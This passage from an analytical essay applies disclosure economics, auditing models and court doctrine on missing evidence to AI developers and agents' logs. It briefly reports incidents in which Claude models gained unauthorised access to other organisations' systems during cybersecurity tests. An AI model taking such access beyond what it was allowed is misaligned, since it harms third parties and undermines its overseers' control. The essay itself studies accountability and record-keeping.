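People also don't fully satisfy the fifth premise. Jin, Luca and Martin tested it in an experiment in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player had to guess the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. Players mostly revealed high numbers and hid low ones, but the guessers didn't lower their guesses enough when told nothing, so staying silent earned players more than the theory predicts. Members of the public who don't know that a developer ran a test are likely to be even less sceptical.

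### When there may be nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye objected to the first premise in 1985. If buyers can't be sure that a company has any evidence, a company that withholds unfavourable evidence can pass for one that has none.

Suppose the quality of a model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer holds evidence of it with probability p and can publish the evidence or say nothing. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect. The developer will withhold evidence of quality below some threshold, t.

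A silent developer is then one of two kinds. It has no evidence, with probability 1 − p and an average quality of ½. Or it is hiding a result below t, with probability p × t and an average quality of t/2. A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so t has to equal the average quality of all the silent developers:

`t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]`

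Solving this for t gives

`t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))`

| Chance that a developer holds evidence | It withholds results below | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

If half of all developers hold evidence, silence should lower a buyer's estimate only from 0.50 to 0.41, and most silent developers have nothing to show. If nine in ten hold evidence, a smaller share of them withhold it, but a silent developer is probably hiding something. As the proportion holding evidence approaches 1, the threshold below which they withhold it falls to zero and the unravelling argument works again.

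A developer can also hold evidence without knowing it. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. If someone had asked in early August whether there were any more incidents, Anthropic could have honestly answered "none that we know of" while holding evidence of the fourth.

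Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other cases as severe. When a holder says that it has nothing, others therefore have reason to ask where it looked. They can test a claim to have found nothing in 481 million transcripts if the holder also says how it chose them. The gap in the July search was discovered because someone assembled the transcripts for a second reader.

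AI tools may also change how readers interpret silence. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a finance paper, models investors who use generative AI to read company disclosures. It predicts that companies will withhold more as this use grows. An AI tool may invent information about a company that has said nothing, which makes the silence less conspicuous. Companies also gain less from disclosing information that is only slightly favourable, because investors discount it as a possible error.

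### What a committed log changes

A log can remove the excuse Dye described. Suppose a developer's log has an entry for a safety test on 3 May, with a salted hash of the result, and an outsider holds a checkpoint that covers the entry. The developer can no longer say that it never ran the test. For that test, p is 1, and if the other premises hold, buyers can assume the worst about a result the developer won't show.

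Weaker traces have a smaller effect. A cluster's scheduler might show that a job ran for six hours after the developer finished training the model, but not what the job was. If this raised a buyer's estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.9, withholding a result would benefit the developer only if the result were below 0.24, rather than below 0.41.

The developer could still say that it lost the salt, deleted the result on schedule, or wants to protect a secret. If it refuses an offer to show the result only to a reader who will keep it confidential, secrecy becomes a weaker excuse.

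None of this works for a test that never entered the log. If developers can choose which results to log, an empty log will be no more informative than silence was. It may be worse if buyers believe that a missing entry proves that no test took place. They will then value a silent developer at 0.50, so any developer with a result below 0.50 will keep it out of the log. With p at 0.9, the average quality of the silent developers would be only about 0.30. This is another reason to make developers register tests before they run them.

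### How more auditing can lead to better hiding

Regulators can respond to suspicious silence with more audits. In a model by Gans and Holden (US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35878, October 2026), more auditing deters some violations, but companies conceal the remaining ones more thoroughly.

A fall in the number of violations that auditors find is hard to interpret, because companies may be hiding them better. Suppose 100 violations take place in a year and auditors find 30% of them. The regulator then doubles its audits, which deters 30 violations, but the companies behind the other 70 hide them so well that auditors find only 20%. The number of findings falls from 30 to 14. A regulator that assumed its auditors were still finding 30% would conclude that about 47 violations had taken place, when there were really 70. It could better estimate the true number by planting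 test violations and counting how many its auditors catch.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) presents a related model of regulators that use AI to detect violations. A modest investment can create a backlog instead of deterring anyone, especially if staff have to review each case the AI flags. False alarms then matter as much as the ability to detect violations, because they use up reviewers' time. If companies can also use AI to change their conduct more cheaply, the regulator has to invest more to deter them.

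Both models are theoretical, but they give a reason to rely on records that a company can't easily avoid creating, such as the mail gateway's, rather than on more frequent inspection of records it controls.

### What courts infer from missing evidence

Courts have drawn conclusions from withheld evidence for centuries. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. Nobody could say what they were worth. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume its stones were of the finest quality.

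This is an *adverse inference*. The goldsmith's case nearly satisfied the premises of the unravelling argument, because he plainly had the stones, could have shown them without difficulty or expense, and would have gained by showing that they were poor.

Electronic records are harder, because organisations delete huge numbers of them for ordinary reasons. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs their loss. A judge who is considering an adverse inference has to work through several questions:

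1. Should the party have preserved the information because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one?
2. Did it lose the information by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is the information impossible to restore or replace from another source?
4. Did the party intend to deprive its opponent of the information?

If all four answers are yes, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or even decide the case against the party. If only the first three are yes, the judge can order measures to repair any harm to the opponent's case, but can't impose those penalties, however careless the party was.

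The fourth question, which became a uniform requirement in 2015, follows the logic of Dye's model. People accidentally lose both good and bad evidence, so an accidental loss reveals little about the contents, but someone who destroys evidence on purpose has usually looked at it first.

Rule 37(e) has a large gap for AI agents because it covers only information that existed and that someone lost. If the refund agent's harness never wrote an entry for the e-mail, there was nothing to preserve, so the operator would be safer under the rule than if it had recorded the e-mail accurately and then deleted the entry.

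Courts also treat silence differently depending on what is at stake. In a US criminal trial, prosecutors may not ask the jury to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as a sign of guilt, but a jury in a civil case may count a refusal to testify against the person who refused. Companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so a developer can't rely on it to withhold its logs.

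### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida case shows how a trace of a missing record can change a lawsuit. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

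The car had recorded video and sensor data from the moments before the crash. According to Electrek, a news site that reported on the trial transcripts, the car sent the data to Tesla's servers in a single package within about three minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla then had the only readily accessible copy, but for years it told the families' lawyers that it didn't have the data.

The lawyers eventually obtained a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer. Their forensic expert found the package's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a hash that computers use to confirm that a file has arrived intact. Tesla could no longer plausibly claim that the package had never existed, and it found the data on its server.

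The two sides disagree about why this took so long. The families' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding the evidence. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reports Tesla's explanation that it made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. A large company can lose track of a file, as Anthropic did with its transcripts, but Anthropic found and published its own error, while Tesla corrected its account only after its opponents had shown it the evidence.

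In August 2025, the jury held McGee about two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay roughly $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing in part that the evidence about hidden or lost data was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant" (Fortune, 2025). She refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

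Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, the Chamber and three other industry groups filed a brief objecting to the size of the punitive damages and to what they regard as a new duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed another brief supporting Tesla the same day.

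The jury saw the missing data, so it didn't have to guess what the data contained. Rule 37(e) wouldn't have applied to the package either, because the families' lawyers had recovered it. Nobody can tell how much of the $200 million was a response to the missing data, since juries don't explain their awards. The families recovered the evidence only because the car's computer had survived for years and still held a few lines about a deleted file. When an AI agent runs on its operator's own servers, nobody else has a comparable machine to examine.

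### Who should bear the uncertainty

An auditor who can't settle a claim can return Zhao's verdict of "undecidable" and stop, but a court still has to decide the case and a buyer still has to decide whether to use the system. If they can't find out what happened, their decision has to go against someone by default.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose that auditors state the scope of every record on which an opinion relies: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer left out and why. Without a declared scope, the record can't support conclusions beyond what was directly observed. They illustrate the danger with a register of web pages whose operator had to exclude 82 addresses because its program might have read only part of each page. In 74 of these cases, the program had stopped at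 exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of such a reading would pass every check for tampering and still cover only the beginning of the page.

This is a good rule for auditors, but its effect depends on who has to prove what. An unclear record counts against the refund agent's operator if the operator must show that it complied with a policy. If the customer must instead show that the operator broke the policy, the record counts against the customer, who had no control over it.

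US employment law shifts the burden of proof when an employer fails to keep legally required records. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages, but their employer hadn't recorded their hours properly. The Supreme Court held that the workers needed only enough evidence for a reasonable estimate. The employer then had to prove the exact hours or show that the estimate was unreasonable. The court reasoned that an employer would otherwise benefit from its own failure to keep records.

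The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does something similar for products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Courts must also protect trade secrets during disclosure, which makes secrecy a weaker excuse for withholding evidence. The directive probably wouldn't help the refund agent's customer, because a leaked file isn't in itself a harm it covers.

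One reason not to presume the worst about every missing record is that honest operators lose records too. A small firm with one overworked administrator will lose more of them than a large firm that wants to hide something. A rule that did so would also encourage operators to store everything for as long as possible, including customers' private messages, in case a gap counted against them.

The Mt. Clemens approach avoids much of this, because it applies only if the employer had a legal duty to keep the record and the workers can show that they did the work. For an AI agent, the equivalents would be a logging duty that covers the action and some outside evidence that the action took place. The mail gateway's record of delivery could be that evidence for the refund agent's e-mail. The customer would still need a law that requires operators to log external e-mails, and the AI Act doesn't require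 this for an agent that handles refunds.

The penalty for silence can also vary with the decision. A regulator can reasonably refuse to let a developer release a model until it sees a particular test result, because the developer can end the delay by producing the result. But the regulator should need evidence of a violation before it fines the developer. A buyer can set terms before any dispute by writing into the contract which actions the operator must log, who else will hold checkpoints, and that the operator will pay for a loss if the relevant entry is missing. An honest operator that expects to lose few records would expect to pay little under that last term, so a refusal to offer it is some evidence that the operator is dishonest or expects to lose more.
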